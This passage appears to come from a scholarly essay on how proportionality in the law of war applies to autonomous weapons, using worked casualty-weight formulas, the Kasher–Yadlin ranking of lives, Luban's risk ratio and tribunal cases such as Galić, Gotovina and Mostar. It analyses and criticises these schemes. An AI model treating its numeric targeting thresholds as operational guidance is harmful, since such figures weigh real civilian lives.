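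The investigators also asked the screeners what an adolescent was. One gave an age range of 9 to 14 and considered adolescents non-hostile. The other gave 7 to 13 and added that adolescents are considered dangerous in a war. Software trained on the first screener's labels could treat a twelve-year-old very differently from software trained on the second's.

### A wrong label in the calculation

In a weapon with fixed weights, each person's label determines how much they add to H: w for a child, 1 for an adult civilian and 0 for a fighter. By the second exchange about children, the screeners had counted 21 military-age males and two possible children. If w is 2 and the software labels all the men as fighters, H is 4. Relabelling the children as adult civilians reduces H to 2, and relabelling them as fighters reduces it to 0. Everyone was a civilian, so the correct figure for that count is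 25, of which the men account for 21. Raising w would not have added the men to the total. The count itself was also wrong because it included no women, and observers saw women in the wreckage within six minutes of the strike.

If the software mistakes a child for an adult civilian, the child loses the extra weight but is no worse off than under equal weights. The greater danger is using the same age estimate to decide both how much a civilian counts and whether someone is a civilian at all. In Uruzgan, once the children were being called adolescents, the controller could speak of them as potential fighters. A safer design would accept a small figure as evidence that someone is a civilian, but would never treat an adult-sized figure as evidence that someone is not.

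Mistaking an adult for a child can also kill people if the weapon is choosing between attacks. If the figure to the west of the launcher is really a short adult, a weapon with a child weight of 4 will still attack from the east, and three adults will die instead of one.

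## Soldiers, the wounded and prisoners in the balance

A strike can kill or save people who are not civilians. Destroying a troop carrier may save some of the attacker's infantry, and the same blast may kill a wounded enemy soldier lying beside it. An ordering of persons needs a place for both. The clearest published ordering that includes soldiers is Israeli. In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin set out whose lives a democratic state should put first when it fights terrorism:

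1. its own citizens, other than soldiers in combat
2. other people who have no part in terrorism and are under the state's effective control
3. its own soldiers
4. people who have no part in terrorism and are outside its control
5. people indirectly involved in terrorism
6. people directly involved in terrorism

The fifth class includes preachers who praise past suicide bombers and people who issue posters honouring them. Ranking such sympathizers below other civilians departs from IHL, but most of the controversy has been about ranking the state's soldiers above foreign civilians.

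The ranking's influence is unclear. Khalidi (2010), in *The Most Moral Army in the World*, found no complete published text of the code and relied on two articles from 2005. Israel denies that it put its soldiers' lives before those of Palestinian civilians in the Gaza war of 2008–2009. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, report that three members of a committee that revised the Israeli army's ethical code thought Kasher's position violated it.

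### Four views of what a soldier's life is worth

Kasher considers a building that holds both terrorists and foreign civilians. Bombing it would kill many civilians but no soldiers, while storming it would kill fewer civilians but endanger soldiers. He concludes that the army should bomb it, because a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. He adds that if the state does not control the area, it is not responsible for the terrorists living among civilians.

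Kasher and Yadlin (2016) later defended the ranking in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, where they deny demanding "zero risk" for soldiers. Ground combat is dangerous anyway, and they want soldiers to reduce civilian harm as far as possible without adding to that danger. They also require every attack to be proportionate. In *The Principle of Proportionality*, Geiss (2012) asks how they could confine this reasoning to terrorism, since a state owes its citizens the same duties in any war.

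Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, who criticized the ranking in 2009, want soldiers to take the same care with civilians whichever side they belong to. Soldiers, unlike civilians, have the training and weapons to injure others and protect themselves, and shifting risk onto civilians spreads the violence beyond the two armies. Soldiers who come under fire from a rooftop should therefore try to get close enough to see who is in the building or to aim at the gunmen, instead of calling in an air strike. Margalit and Walzer make an exception for risks that are suicidal or would make the mission nearly impossible.

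Kasher and Yadlin reply that soldiers face mines, tunnels and deliberate fire, whereas civilians can often leave after a warning. They also object that Walzer's later standard, "some risk", is too vague, because each commander would interpret it differently. Finally, they argue that the army loses surprise whenever it tries to separate terrorists from their neighbours, which endangers the mission, so Walzer's own exception would always excuse soldiers from trying. This last argument goes too far, because in the rooftop case the shooting has already started and the army has little surprise left to lose.

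Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, reaches a conclusion close to Walzer's but values all lives equally. He separates protecting people from the enemy, which a state owes mainly to its own civilians, from protecting them from its own violence, which it owes to everyone. To compare a safer tactic for soldiers with a more dangerous one, he uses a risk transfer ratio:

risk transfer ratio = extra risk to civilians ÷ risk spared to soldiers

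If both risks are measured in expected deaths, a ratio above one means that the tactic safer for soldiers is expected to kill more civilians than the number of soldiers it saves, and Luban rejects it. He also considers a stricter standard, which sets the limit below one because of soldiers' professional duties. Because modern soldiers have armour, training and medical support, he expects the ratio for bombing to exceed one in nearly every case. Bohrer and Osiel doubt this, since the enemy deliberately seeks out soldiers and may lawfully pursue them when they retreat.

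Casualty figures alone cannot settle that disagreement. The philosopher Jeff McMahan estimates that in one Israeli campaign, Israeli forces probably killed more than a hundred Palestinian civilians for every Israeli soldier killed by Palestinian fighters. But Luban's ratio requires knowing how many soldiers and civilians would have died if the army had fought differently.

Thomas Hurka (2005) also values one of a state's own soldiers at roughly one enemy civilian, but he allows a government to favour its own citizens. That partiality alone would rank the soldier above the foreign civilian, so something must offset it, presumably the risks that come with being a soldier. The view fits the common intuition that nationality and military service both matter, but it is hard to see why the two should cancel out exactly, especially for a conscript. Luban's distinction raises a further difficulty,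 because a duty to rescue one's own people first does not obviously include permission to kill others to do so.

Two invented cases show where these views diverge. In the first, storming a building would kill one soldier and two civilians, while bombing it would kill twelve civilians. The risk transfer ratio is (12 − 2) ÷ 1, or 10. In the second, storming would kill six soldiers and two civilians, while bombing would kill five civilians, so the ratio is (5 − 2) ÷ 6, or one half. Suppose bombing would be proportionate in both cases.

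| View | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Kasher and Yadlin | Bomb | Bomb |
| Margalit and Walzer | Storm | Storm, unless the risk is close to suicidal |
| Luban, at one to one | Storm | May bomb |
| Hurka, at one to one | Storm | May bomb |

### Force protection as military advantage

The proportionality rule does not mention the attacker's soldiers, so their safety can be weighed against civilian harm only if it counts as military advantage. Australia and New Zealand declared that it does when they ratified the Protocol. Australia's 1991 declaration states that military advantage "involves a variety of considerations including the security of attacking forces", and New Zealand's 1988 declaration uses almost identical words (both are in the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). Neither specifies how much weight that security should have.

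Geiss regards force protection as a legitimate factor in planning any attack, but describes considerable controversy over how far it can be weighed against civilian casualties. He compares an enemy tank that is attacking troops with the same tank driving through a village. Destroying the tank while it is attacking brings a greater advantage because it also saves the troops under fire. Bohrer and Osiel point out that if force protection carried no weight, soldiers could not return fire when even one civilian might be hurt.

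The main objection to counting force protection is that it tilts the balance against civilians. Nearly every successful attack makes some soldier a little safer, so an army could cite this to justify more civilian deaths almost anywhere. Geiss quotes the lawyer Stefan Oeter's warning that the more technology lets an army keep its soldiers out of danger, the more civilian harm it will tend to find justified. The requirement that an advantage be "concrete and direct" partly limits this. Destroying a tank that is firing on a platoon clearly qualifies, but destroying one that might meet the platoon next month is much more doubtful.

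Luban also rejects the argument that an army may spare its soldiers at civilians' expense because the public at home will not tolerate losses. If that were a valid reason, countries with less will to fight would have weaker duties towards enemy civilians. He also objects to valuing a soldier both as a human being and as a military asset, which he calls double counting, since nobody counts a civilian twice.

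Bohrer and Osiel reply that these are two separate kinds of value and that the second varies with the mission. They imagine an enemy plot to assassinate the army's chief of staff, which the army can stop only by attacking first. They think protecting her could justify more than one civilian death because losing her would do so much military damage. The example is persuasive, but it does not support a general priority for soldiers, because it depends on what this particular soldier contributes to the war, which the label "own soldier" does not include.

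An autonomous weapon has no crew, so flying lower to get a better look at the people around a target endangers only the machine. Geiss cites Michael Schmitt's view that the survival of equipment is also a proper consideration, so the army may count the loss of the machine as a military disadvantage. But the machine has no right to life, and Kasher's argument about the citizen in uniform does not apply to it. The soldiers whose safety still counts in the balance are those the target threatens, such as the infantry resting two kilometres from the troop carrier at the village well.

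That case shows how much depends on the weight a soldier gets. Suppose that all the people at the well count equally, so the three children and two adults give an H of 5, leaving aside for now the enemy soldier on the ground. Suppose also that destroying the carrier would justify one civilian death even if it saved no soldiers, and that the carrier would otherwise kill four of the infantry. If each soldier saved raises the limit by k, then

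T = 1 + 4k

If k is one half, T is 3 and the munition holds fire, but if k is 1, T is 5 and it may strike. These numbers are invented, and the four deaths are the hardest to estimate. If the carrier has stopped because its engine failed, it might threaten nobody, in which case T is 1 whatever k is.

### What strict priority for soldiers would permit

No value of k can represent strict priority for the army's own soldiers. Under such a priority, the munition would strike the carrier whether five people or five hundred were at the well, even if the carrier posed only a small risk to the infantry.

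Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine gives a similar result when the probability of a threat is low or unknown. Commanders are then to compare the worst possible outcome of each option, using the ranking of persons to decide which is worse. The worst outcome is that soldiers die if the munition holds fire, and that the villagers die if it strikes. The soldiers' deaths rank as worse, so the doctrine favours the strike, although its separate requirement of proportionality might still forbid it.

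Strict priority for soldiers is incompatible with the proportionality rule, because it would mean that no amount of civilian harm could ever be excessive for a given advantage. Bohrer and Osiel conclude that commanders who always put their soldiers' lives before those of foreign civilians violate IHL. In their reading, soldiers must always accept more than a trivial risk to protect civilians. Beyond that minimum, the risk they must take depends on the target, the urgency and the technology available, and commanders have considerable discretion.

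Kasher and Yadlin can answer that they also require proportionality, so no army following them would bomb five hundred villagers to save one soldier. This is a fair defence of their doctrine as a whole, but it relies on the proportionality test, not the ranking, to protect the villagers. They also count reduced risk to soldiers as part of military advantage, so whoever applies the test has to decide how many civilian deaths a given reduction can justify. Any such figure gives k a finite value, so the priority is no longer strict.

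The opposite ordering, with every civilian ranked strictly above the army's own soldiers, would work much like an absolute bar on harming civilians. Few armies would want it, because the munition would let the carrier attack the infantry if even one civilian were at the well.

### Protected people who are not civilians

The calculation so far leaves out the enemy soldier on the ground beside the carrier. If he is badly wounded, nobody may target him, but he is still not a civilian. With k at 1, the munition may strike if he does not count, because H and T are both 5. If he counts as one person, H is 6 and the munition must hold fire.

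Kasher and Yadlin's ranking does not resolve this, because none of its six classes is for enemy fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. The same uncertainty applies to military doctors, chaplains and prisoners held near a target. Some of those prisoners may be the attacker's own captured soldiers, whom an army would be unlikely to ignore.

Under the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, as revised in December 2016, attackers generally do not have to consider wounded soldiers or military medical staff when they judge whether incidental harm would be excessive, though they must still take feasible precautions to reduce harm to these people. The manual bases this rule on the wording of the treaties, which mention only civilians. Elsewhere it describes the wounded and medical staff as "deemed to have accepted the risk" that comes with being close to military operations.

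*Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016), an analysis on the legal website Just Security, accepts this reading of the treaties but denies that it settles what customary law requires. The manual cites no authority for applying one rule to the wounded but not the other. The Australian, Canadian and New Zealand manuals refer more broadly to protected persons, and the ICRC also thinks that the wounded count. The US military's own 2009 collateral damage method included prisoners, the wounded and military medical staff among the people whose deaths must not be excessive.

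The argument from accepted risk is weak too. A medic may have chosen to work near the fighting, but a man with a shattered leg is there because he cannot leave. The lawyer Geoffrey Corn defends the manual's compromise as consistent with commanders' instincts and practice. If he is right, the dispute may not change many decisions, and Just Security itself doubts that American commanders often order strikes that would cause excessive harm to such people. But software has no such instincts, and if its designers give the wounded a weight of 0, it will leave them out of every calculation.

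Sari and Tinkler, in *Collateral Damage and the Enemy*, start from a real question about targeting, in which an air strike leaves every fighter in a group dead or incapacitated except one, who mounts a heavy machine gun and fires on friendly troops. A second air strike would be safer for those troops than advancing on foot, but it could kill the wounded men around him. The attacker needs to know whether killing any number of them would make the strike disproportionate.

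Sari and Tinkler find the American position puzzling. The proportionality rule serves partly to acknowledge that some incidental harm to civilians is lawful. If the rule does not cover wounded soldiers, it is unclear what permits an attacker to harm them incidentally. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to kill or wound a person who is hors de combat, and the court's definition of the crime does not distinguish direct from incidental harm. Taken literally, the American position could give the wounded more protection than civilians, which the Department of Defense surely did not intend.

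Sari and Tinkler derive a separate duty, without widening the meaning of "civilian", from the ban on unnecessary destruction and from the obligation to "respect and protect" the wounded and certain others. Under this "non-civilian proportionality rule", attackers must reduce incidental harm to protected enemy personnel to what is unavoidable, and must justify the remaining harm by the military benefit they expect. Sari and Tinkler urge caution because extending the law's protection to more people could upset the balance between military and humanitarian needs.

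This is the more convincing position, because a duty to spare wounded soldiers where possible makes little sense if any number of them may die for a trivial gain. A programmer must still decide whether to count civilians and wounded soldiers separately or together. Suppose a strike would kill four of each, and the limit is 5. The strike passes if the software tests each group separately, but fails if it adds them together, because H is then 8. Adding them seems closer to the purpose of both protections, since the same military gain would otherwise justify two sets of deaths.

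### When the class changes before impact

Sari and Tinkler's case also shows how an attack can change which class its targets belong to. Suppose the group had eight fighters. Before the first strike, software would correctly label all eight as lawful targets and add nothing to H for them. The strike kills three, wounds four so badly that they cannot defend themselves, and leaves one at the machine gun. If the wounded count toward H, its value for the second strike is 4, but software that keeps the old labels will still calculate it as 0.

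A soldier's status can change in a second or two without any strike. He may gain protection by surrendering and lose it just as quickly by opening fire. If the weapon is aimed at him, his surrender makes the attack unlawful, regardless of any weight or casualty limit. If it is aimed at a nearby vehicle, his surrender adds one more protected person whom the blast may kill.

Suppose a weapon takes twenty seconds from detection to impact, and in each second there is a 1 per cent chance that a person's status changes. The chance of at least one change before impact is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the weapon can check again five seconds before impact, the chance of a change after that check is about 5 per cent. Better cameras would make each check more accurate, but they would not help if a person surrenders after the weapon can no longer turn away.

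Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine presumes that a person who was directly involved in terrorism remains so for another half year, or for some other period that intelligence professionals set. It allows an army to kill on this presumption alone, but only after a thorough search for evidence against it and only if no bystander is at risk. Under Additional Protocol I, by contrast, a civilian who takes up arms regains protection as soon as he stops taking a direct part in hostilities. A weapon that kept a person labelled as directly involved for six months could therefore attack him after he had been a protected civilian for most of that time.

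An attacker does not break the law merely because a soldier surrendered too late for anyone to stop the weapon. The attacker has a much weaker defence if the weapon could have rechecked the target but its software kept the first classification. The duty to call off an attack begins when its unlawfulness becomes apparent, and a weapon that stops checking after classifying a target cannot detect a later surrender that makes the attack unlawful.

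## What courts and prosecutors have required

Few judges have had to decide whether an attack on a lawful target did excessive harm to civilians. Most of the cases come from the wars in the former Yugoslavia, and several of the others ended when a prosecutor closed the case. None involved an autonomous weapon, but they show whose judgment counts and on what information. The outcome of one case depended on a fixed number that judges had applied to four towns.

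### Unlike values and the reasonable commander

After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 during the Kosovo crisis, a committee advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to open a war crimes investigation. In 2000 the committee reported that the proportionality rule was much easier to state than to apply, because it requires comparing unlike things. The committee considered some questions unresolved, including what relative values to give military advantage and civilian injury, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces to spare civilians.

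The committee thought that it "may be necessary" to settle such questions case by case and that the answers may depend on who gives them. A human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably choose different values, and commanders with different training might disagree in close cases. The committee proposed leaving the choice to the "reasonable military commander", and expected such commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

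This counts against any claim to have found the correct weights for a weapon. It is weaker authority for a legal duty to judge each case separately, because "may be necessary" is tentative and the committee was only advising a prosecutor. The committee had also relied exclusively on documents, according to the ICTY's report.

One of the incidents the committee examined was the bombing of the Serbian state television building in Belgrade, which killed between 10 and 17 people. Broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours, so the attack seemed to have achieved little. The committee treated the bombing as part of a wider attack on Yugoslavia's military communications and concluded that the casualties, though "unfortunately high", did not appear clearly disproportionate. It did not explain how much disruption would justify one death.

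The committee also considered the whole campaign. NATO had flown 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians, or roughly one for every 21 sorties. The committee saw no sign in these figures that the campaign was aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. Van den Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, objects that the committee never explained what standard it used. The average also doesn't show how deadly the worst strikes were. By Human Rights Watch's count, more than three-fifths of the deaths occurred in 12 of 90 incidents.

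A weapon that applies the same casualty limit repeatedly also raises the problem of cumulative deaths. In the Kupreškić case, decided in January 2000, an ICTY trial chamber suggested that repeated attacks might together be unlawful even if each one alone fell in a grey area. The committee replied that attacks that are each lawful do not become a crime merely by accumulating. Suppose a weapon with a limit of four makes a hundred strikes, each expected to kill four civilians. Under the committee's view, the 400 expected deaths are no crime if each strike was lawful, but under the trial chamber's view, the total could count against the army if most of the strikes were borderline.

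### A football match and a sniper

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. On 1 June 1993, about 200 people were watching a football match in a car park in the Dobrinja district when two shells exploded, killing more than 10 people and injuring about 100. In December 2003, the trial judges said the test for such attacks was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The ICRC's *Trial Chamber, Judgement and Opinion* reprints the passage.

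According to the ICTY's case summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic*, about half of the victims at the match were soldiers. That did not help the defence, because the proportionality test depends on what the attacker could have expected, not on the result.

There was no evidence that the corps knew about the match. The majority added that even if it had known and had aimed at the soldiers, an attack on a crowd of that size, "including numerous children", would clearly have been expected to cause excessive harm. The judges did not estimate the military advantage of killing the soldiers. Van den Boogaard quotes the lawyer Rogier Bartels, who thinks the remark about excessive harm was unnecessary because the gunners could not see whom they were hitting, which made the attack indiscriminate whatever its military advantage. The finding of excess therefore concerns a hypothetical attack, and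 the judges chose one so clearly excessive that they did not need to say where the limit lay.

Three years later, in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on the state's policy of killing suspected terrorists. It called proportionality "an ethical test" that balances conflicting values and interests, and gave the example of a sniper firing at soldiers or civilians from his balcony. Shooting back is proportionate even if it hurts a neighbour or a passer-by, but bombing the house from the air and hurting dozens of residents and passers-by is not. The hard cases lie between these extremes, and the court wanted to consider them one by one, so it declined to rule in advance that all targeted killings were lawful or that all were unlawful.

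A casualty limit could reproduce the court's answers in both easy cases. If hurting one bystander counts as 1, any limit from 1 to about 20 permits the shot and forbids the bomb. The example therefore does not show that numerical limits are useless, but it does not help in choosing between a limit of 2 and a limit of 20, and most difficult strikes would fall in that range.

The Israeli Supreme Court also required the army to have well-verified information about the person it attacks, and to arrest him instead if that is feasible. A thorough and independent investigation must follow the attack. An army that used autonomous weapons for such attacks would need records detailed enough for an investigator to reconstruct what the software had detected and why the weapon fired.

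### The 200-metre standard in Gotovina

In August 1995 the Croatian army attacked the Krajina, then under Serb control, and shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac. An ICTY trial chamber later sentenced the commander, General Ante Gotovina, to 24 years in prison. The verdict depended heavily on the shelling, as the passages reprinted in Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* show. The trial judges considered the shelling unlawful and blamed it for the deportation of some 20,000 civilians.

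To decide whether the shelling was unlawful, the judges had to work out what the gunners had been aiming at. They had heard three witnesses testify about accuracy. They accepted that the gunners had fired at a lawful target if the known impact was within 200 metres of it, and treated impacts farther from any lawful target as evidence of an indiscriminate attack.

| Witness | Weapon and distance | Error described |
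|---|---|---|
| Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range from internal factors, and 18 to 60 m more for each external factor, such as wind |
| Rajčić, Croatian artillery chief | 130 mm gun at 26 km | About 70 to 75 m in distance |
| Leslie, UN officer in Knin | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | Within 400 m is acceptable for a first shot |

None of them had suggested a 200-metre margin. The ICTY's appeal judges (2012) found that the trial chamber had erred by not linking the figure to any evidence and by giving no reasons for it. They also criticized the trial judges for using the same margin for towns whose distances from the guns differed by as much as eight kilometres, despite accepting that shells scatter more widely as distance increases. The trial judges had used that margin for both guns and rocket launchers, although the rocket launchers were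 less accurate. For Obrovac, they had made no finding about which weapons fired or from where.

The appeals chamber was unanimous on this point, according to the ICTY's reading of the judgment in court, but split three to two over the consequences. The majority reasoned that without a reliable margin of error it could not rule out that the gunners had aimed every shell at a lawful target. Gotovina's lawyers had argued that only 13 impacts would fall outside a 400-metre margin, and the prosecution had not rebutted this. The majority also held that the gunners might have aimed some shells in Knin at moving military vehicles. It reversed the convictions, with Judges Agius and Pocar dissenting.

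The ICTY judges thus rejected one unexplained number and its uniform use. They did not object to margins of error as such, and they criticized the trial chamber partly for failing to establish one. In a footnote, they say they take no position on whether using weapons with particular ranges of error would be lawful in particular contexts.

The 200-metre standard was a way of inferring what the gunners had aimed at, in a trial where the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. It did not test proportionality, because a shell that landed 30 metres from a barracks would have met the standard even if it could have been expected to kill forty people in the flats next door. Yet the standard would have treated a shell as evidence of an unlawful attack if it landed 300 metres from the barracks, even in an empty field.

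The trial chamber made a separate proportionality finding about Croatian shelling of places in Knin where Milan Martić, the Krajina Serbs' political leader, might have been. It found that the risk to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. The appeal judges accepted that Martić was a lawful target, but criticized the finding because the trial chamber did not concretely assess the military advantage or make findings on the resulting damage or casualties. They gave the finding little weight as evidence of a wider attack on civilians and expressly left open whether it was wrong.

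The first criticism is sound. The second is harder to reconcile with a rule about expected harm, although actual casualties can be evidence of what an attacker should have expected.

In Gotovina, the appeals chamber was reviewing how other judges had handled evidence, so the case does not settle whether an army may give a weapon a casualty limit. But an army that set a limit of 4 for every launcher along a whole front could face similar questions. It would have to explain how it chose that number and why it used the same one in sectors where its own officers thought launchers mattered more or less.

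### The bridge at Mostar

On 8 November 1993 a Bosnian Croat tank shelled the Old Bridge in Mostar all day, until it was close to collapse. The opposing Bosnian army had been using the bridge to move troops, food and equipment, and the inhabitants of a Muslim enclave on the right bank of the river had also relied on it. In its 2013 findings, reprinted by Tribess in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al*, the trial chamber accepted that the bridge was a military target, but a majority held that the effect on civilians was disproportionate to the military advantage. The loss of the bridge left the enclave's residents almost completely isolated, made it impossible for them to get food and medical supplies, and had a "very significant psychological impact" on the town's Muslims.

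The presiding judge, Jean-Claude Antonetti, dissented. He thought proportionality could not apply if the bridge was a military objective, because "there is no such thing as proportionate destruction". Van den Boogaard rejects this as plainly wrong, since the rule applies only when the target is a military objective.

The majority listed the harm and the advantage and then announced the result without explaining how it had compared them. JusticeInfo's *Was the destruction of Old Mostar Bridge a war crime?* makes much the same criticism.

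In November 2017 the appeals chamber overturned the finding. The Blue Shield, which protects cultural property, quotes the judges' reasoning that the bridge was a military target whose destruction offered a definite military advantage. They concluded that destroying it could not, in itself, be wanton destruction unjustified by military necessity. Judge Pocar dissented again. According to SENSE's *DRAMA AS TRIBUNAL DELIVERS ITS LAST VERDICT*, the appeals chamber also quashed the conclusion that the town's Muslims had suffered disproportionate damage.

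The ruling does not establish that any harm is acceptable once the target is military, because the charge was wanton destruction, which is defined differently from a disproportionate attack, and the quoted reasoning does not weigh the civilians' losses against the military advantage. The appeals court overturned the finding that the harm was excessive but did not make its own assessment.

The trial judges were mainly concerned about people elsewhere who would go without food and medicine. If nobody had been on the bridge, software that counted only the people near the target would have calculated an H of 0.

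### "Clearly excessive" in criminal law

A commander can break the proportionality rule without committing a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Statute makes it a crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. Additional Protocol I also prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause harm that is excessive but not clearly so, and it does not require the attacker to know that the harm will occur. Van den Boogaard therefore warns commanders against relying on the criminal threshold, because international humanitarian law protects civilians more strictly.

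If designers set a casualty limit based on which past strikes led to convictions, or trained software on prosecutors' decisions, the weapon would avoid only clearly excessive civilian harm. It would therefore carry out some strikes that the law forbids.

The ICC prosecutor used the higher threshold in a 2014 decision about North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island, in November 2010. South Korea counted 230 rounds, and 180 of them hit the island. About 150 landed in and around military areas and 30 in the civilian area beside them. Two civilians and two soldiers died. The prosecutor applied the test from Galić and concluded that a reasonably well-informed attacker would have expected some civilian casualties, but not very many, because the 1,361 residents lived mostly in one part of the island. She found too little information to believe that the expected harm was clearly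 excessive, and did not open an investigation.

North Korea had not answered the prosecutor's questions, so she had to infer from the results what its commanders had expected. Van den Boogaard accepts that this inference may be enough to justify not investigating. He denies that it can show whether North Korea complied with the proportionality rule, both because the prosecutor lacked the attack plans and because she was looking for clearly excessive harm.

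Germany's federal prosecutor closed a more controversial case in April 2010. In September 2009 Taliban fighters had hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river in Afghanistan. A German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American aircraft to bomb the tankers. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them villagers who had come to collect fuel. The prosecutor found that Klein had believed only insurgents were present, partly because an informant had repeatedly said so. German law requires the attacker to have been certain that disproportionate harm would follow, so on these facts Klein had committed no war crime.

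The prosecutor also argued that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of proportion to the advantage of destroying the tankers and killing Taliban leaders. Because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common measure, the prosecutor would find a breach only where the excess was obvious. The result did not depend on this second argument, and the prosecutor did not explain how the deaths were weighed against the advantage. The Israeli judges had treated harm to dozens of bystanders as excessive for stopping one sniper. The two decisions are compatible only if destroying the tankers and killing the Taliban leaders was worth far more than stopping the sniper.

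In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held, in Hanan v. Germany, that Germany had investigated the strike adequately, but it did not decide whether the strike was proportionate. ICC judges addressed proportionality more directly in March and June 2024, when they issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. For any installations that may have been military objectives, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. However, an arrest warrant requires much less proof than a conviction, and these warrants cover a campaign of strikes, not a single attack.

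### When nobody made the value judgment

ICC judges also use the Elements of Crimes, in which the court's member states set out what prosecutors must prove. Prosecutors generally do not have to prove that the accused personally made a value judgment, so someone can be guilty of inhumane treatment without having thought of it as inhumane. Under a footnote to the crime of excessive incidental harm, however, the accused must have made the value judgment, and the judges assess it based on the information available to the accused at the time.

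The test in Galić was less demanding. According to the ICTY, the prosecution had to prove that the accused launched the attack wilfully, knowing of circumstances that made excessive casualties likely. It did not have to prove that the accused had judged the casualties excessive.

Read literally, the footnote benefits a commander who never compares harm with advantage, because he has made no value judgment. Judges could avoid this result by inferring from what he knew that he did make the comparison. If he knew that two hundred villagers were standing around one truck and bombed it anyway, it would be hard to believe that he never considered whether the harm was excessive. This inference depends on his having known about the villagers.

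The commander who launched the loitering munition over the road did not know about the three children and two adults at the well. The software counted them and compared H with T, but it did not weigh the value of their lives against that of the carrier. The ICC tries only human beings, so a prosecutor would have to look for a value judgment in what people did earlier, when they set the limit or decided to launch.

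If an officer allows up to 500 civilian deaths for any truck and then sends the weapon into a crowded town, that limit records how the officer valued the truck against the townspeople, which might help prove the crime. An army that writes down its limits leaves a prosecutor better evidence than one whose commanders decide by instinct. But if the limit was modest and the software breached it by labelling children as soldiers, nobody knew that the harm would be clearly excessive, so there is probably no crime under this provision.

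Command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes they fail to prevent or punish, does not close this gap because a munition cannot commit a crime. The ICRC extracts from Galić show that a commander is liable under this doctrine only if a subordinate commits one.

The footnote concerns individual guilt, so it does not prove that IHL requires a person to make a fresh judgment before every strike. An attack may violate the proportionality rule, and the state may owe compensation, even if no one can be convicted. But as an army hands more of the comparison to software, the threat of prosecution does less to enforce the rule.

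### General rules as an aid to judgment

These decisions give limited support to a legal duty to judge case by case. The Israeli court stated the duty most directly, but as a national court it does not bind other states. The NATO committee was tentative. The judges in Galić used the phrase "case-by-case" only when discussing when a disproportionate attack suggests that the attacker was actually targeting civilians. Their proportionality test is stronger support than that phrase, because it refers to one attacker's circumstances and information. The best support is the text of the Protocol, which prohibits "an attack" whose expected harm would be excessive and so requires an assessment of each attack.

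None of the rulings forbids commanders from using a general rule as an aid. The NATO committee and the ICC prosecutor both relied on casualty counts, and the appeals judges in Gotovina would evidently have accepted a margin of error based on evidence. Van den Boogaard, who favours graded scales for harm and advantage, thinks commanders should treat the results "as guiding, not as authorising".

Suppose the limit for a strike on a launcher is four expected civilian deaths, and a commander learns that the launcher is a burnt-out wreck. A strike expected to kill three civilians is within the limit, but following the limit would be no defence under the Galić test, because any reasonably well-informed person would expect the harm to be excessive. If the commander had reasonably believed that the launcher worked, the limit might help to show that the decision was reasonable, especially if the army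 could explain how it chose the figure.

"Case by case" could also mean either that the answer must be right for each attack or that a person must consider each attack before it happens. A sufficiently cautious preset limit might meet the first requirement, but no preset limit would be enough for the second. The judges and prosecutors in these cases did not have to choose between the two readings, because a person had ordered every attack they examined.

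## Fixed casualty limits in targeting practice

From the early 2000s until 2018, American commanders worked with preset numbers of civilian casualties for a single strike. Israeli intelligence officers have described similar numbers in Gaza. People approved the strikes in both cases, so neither involved an autonomous weapon, but these numbers are the closest real equivalents of the casualty limit T.

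An army can use a fixed casualty limit to determine who must judge a strike. For instance, a colonel might decide on strikes expected to kill up to five civilians, while a general decides on anything above that. Whoever decides still has to compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. Alternatively, the army can use the limit instead of this comparison, so that any strike expected to kill five civilians or fewer goes ahead.

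The proportionality rule does not specify the rank of the person who decides, so an army may use the number of expected civilian casualties to determine who must approve a strike. But an army that lets this number replace the comparison of expected civilian harm with military advantage will break the rule whenever a strike within the limit is excessive, as it would be against a burnt-out launcher. The wording of a limit may not show how the army uses it. That depends on whether officers still make the comparison for strikes within the limit.

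### How American forces estimate civilian harm

Armed forces predict the incidental harm of a planned strike through collateral damage estimation. Other NATO forces use it too, and the French military's doctrine centre has published its own version, CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014). The fullest public account of the American procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which later versions have replaced. Before a strike, staff had to answer five questions:

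1. Have we positively identified the target?
2. Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon?
3. Could we spare them by using another weapon or method and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian and non-combatant casualties do we expect?
5. Is the harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of protected sites to help with the second question. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, dams and plants that could release toxic chemicals. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, most power stations and food stores. The categories rank sites, not people, and the ranking does not follow the number of lives at risk, since cemeteries and monuments are in Category I and apartment blocks are in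 Category II.

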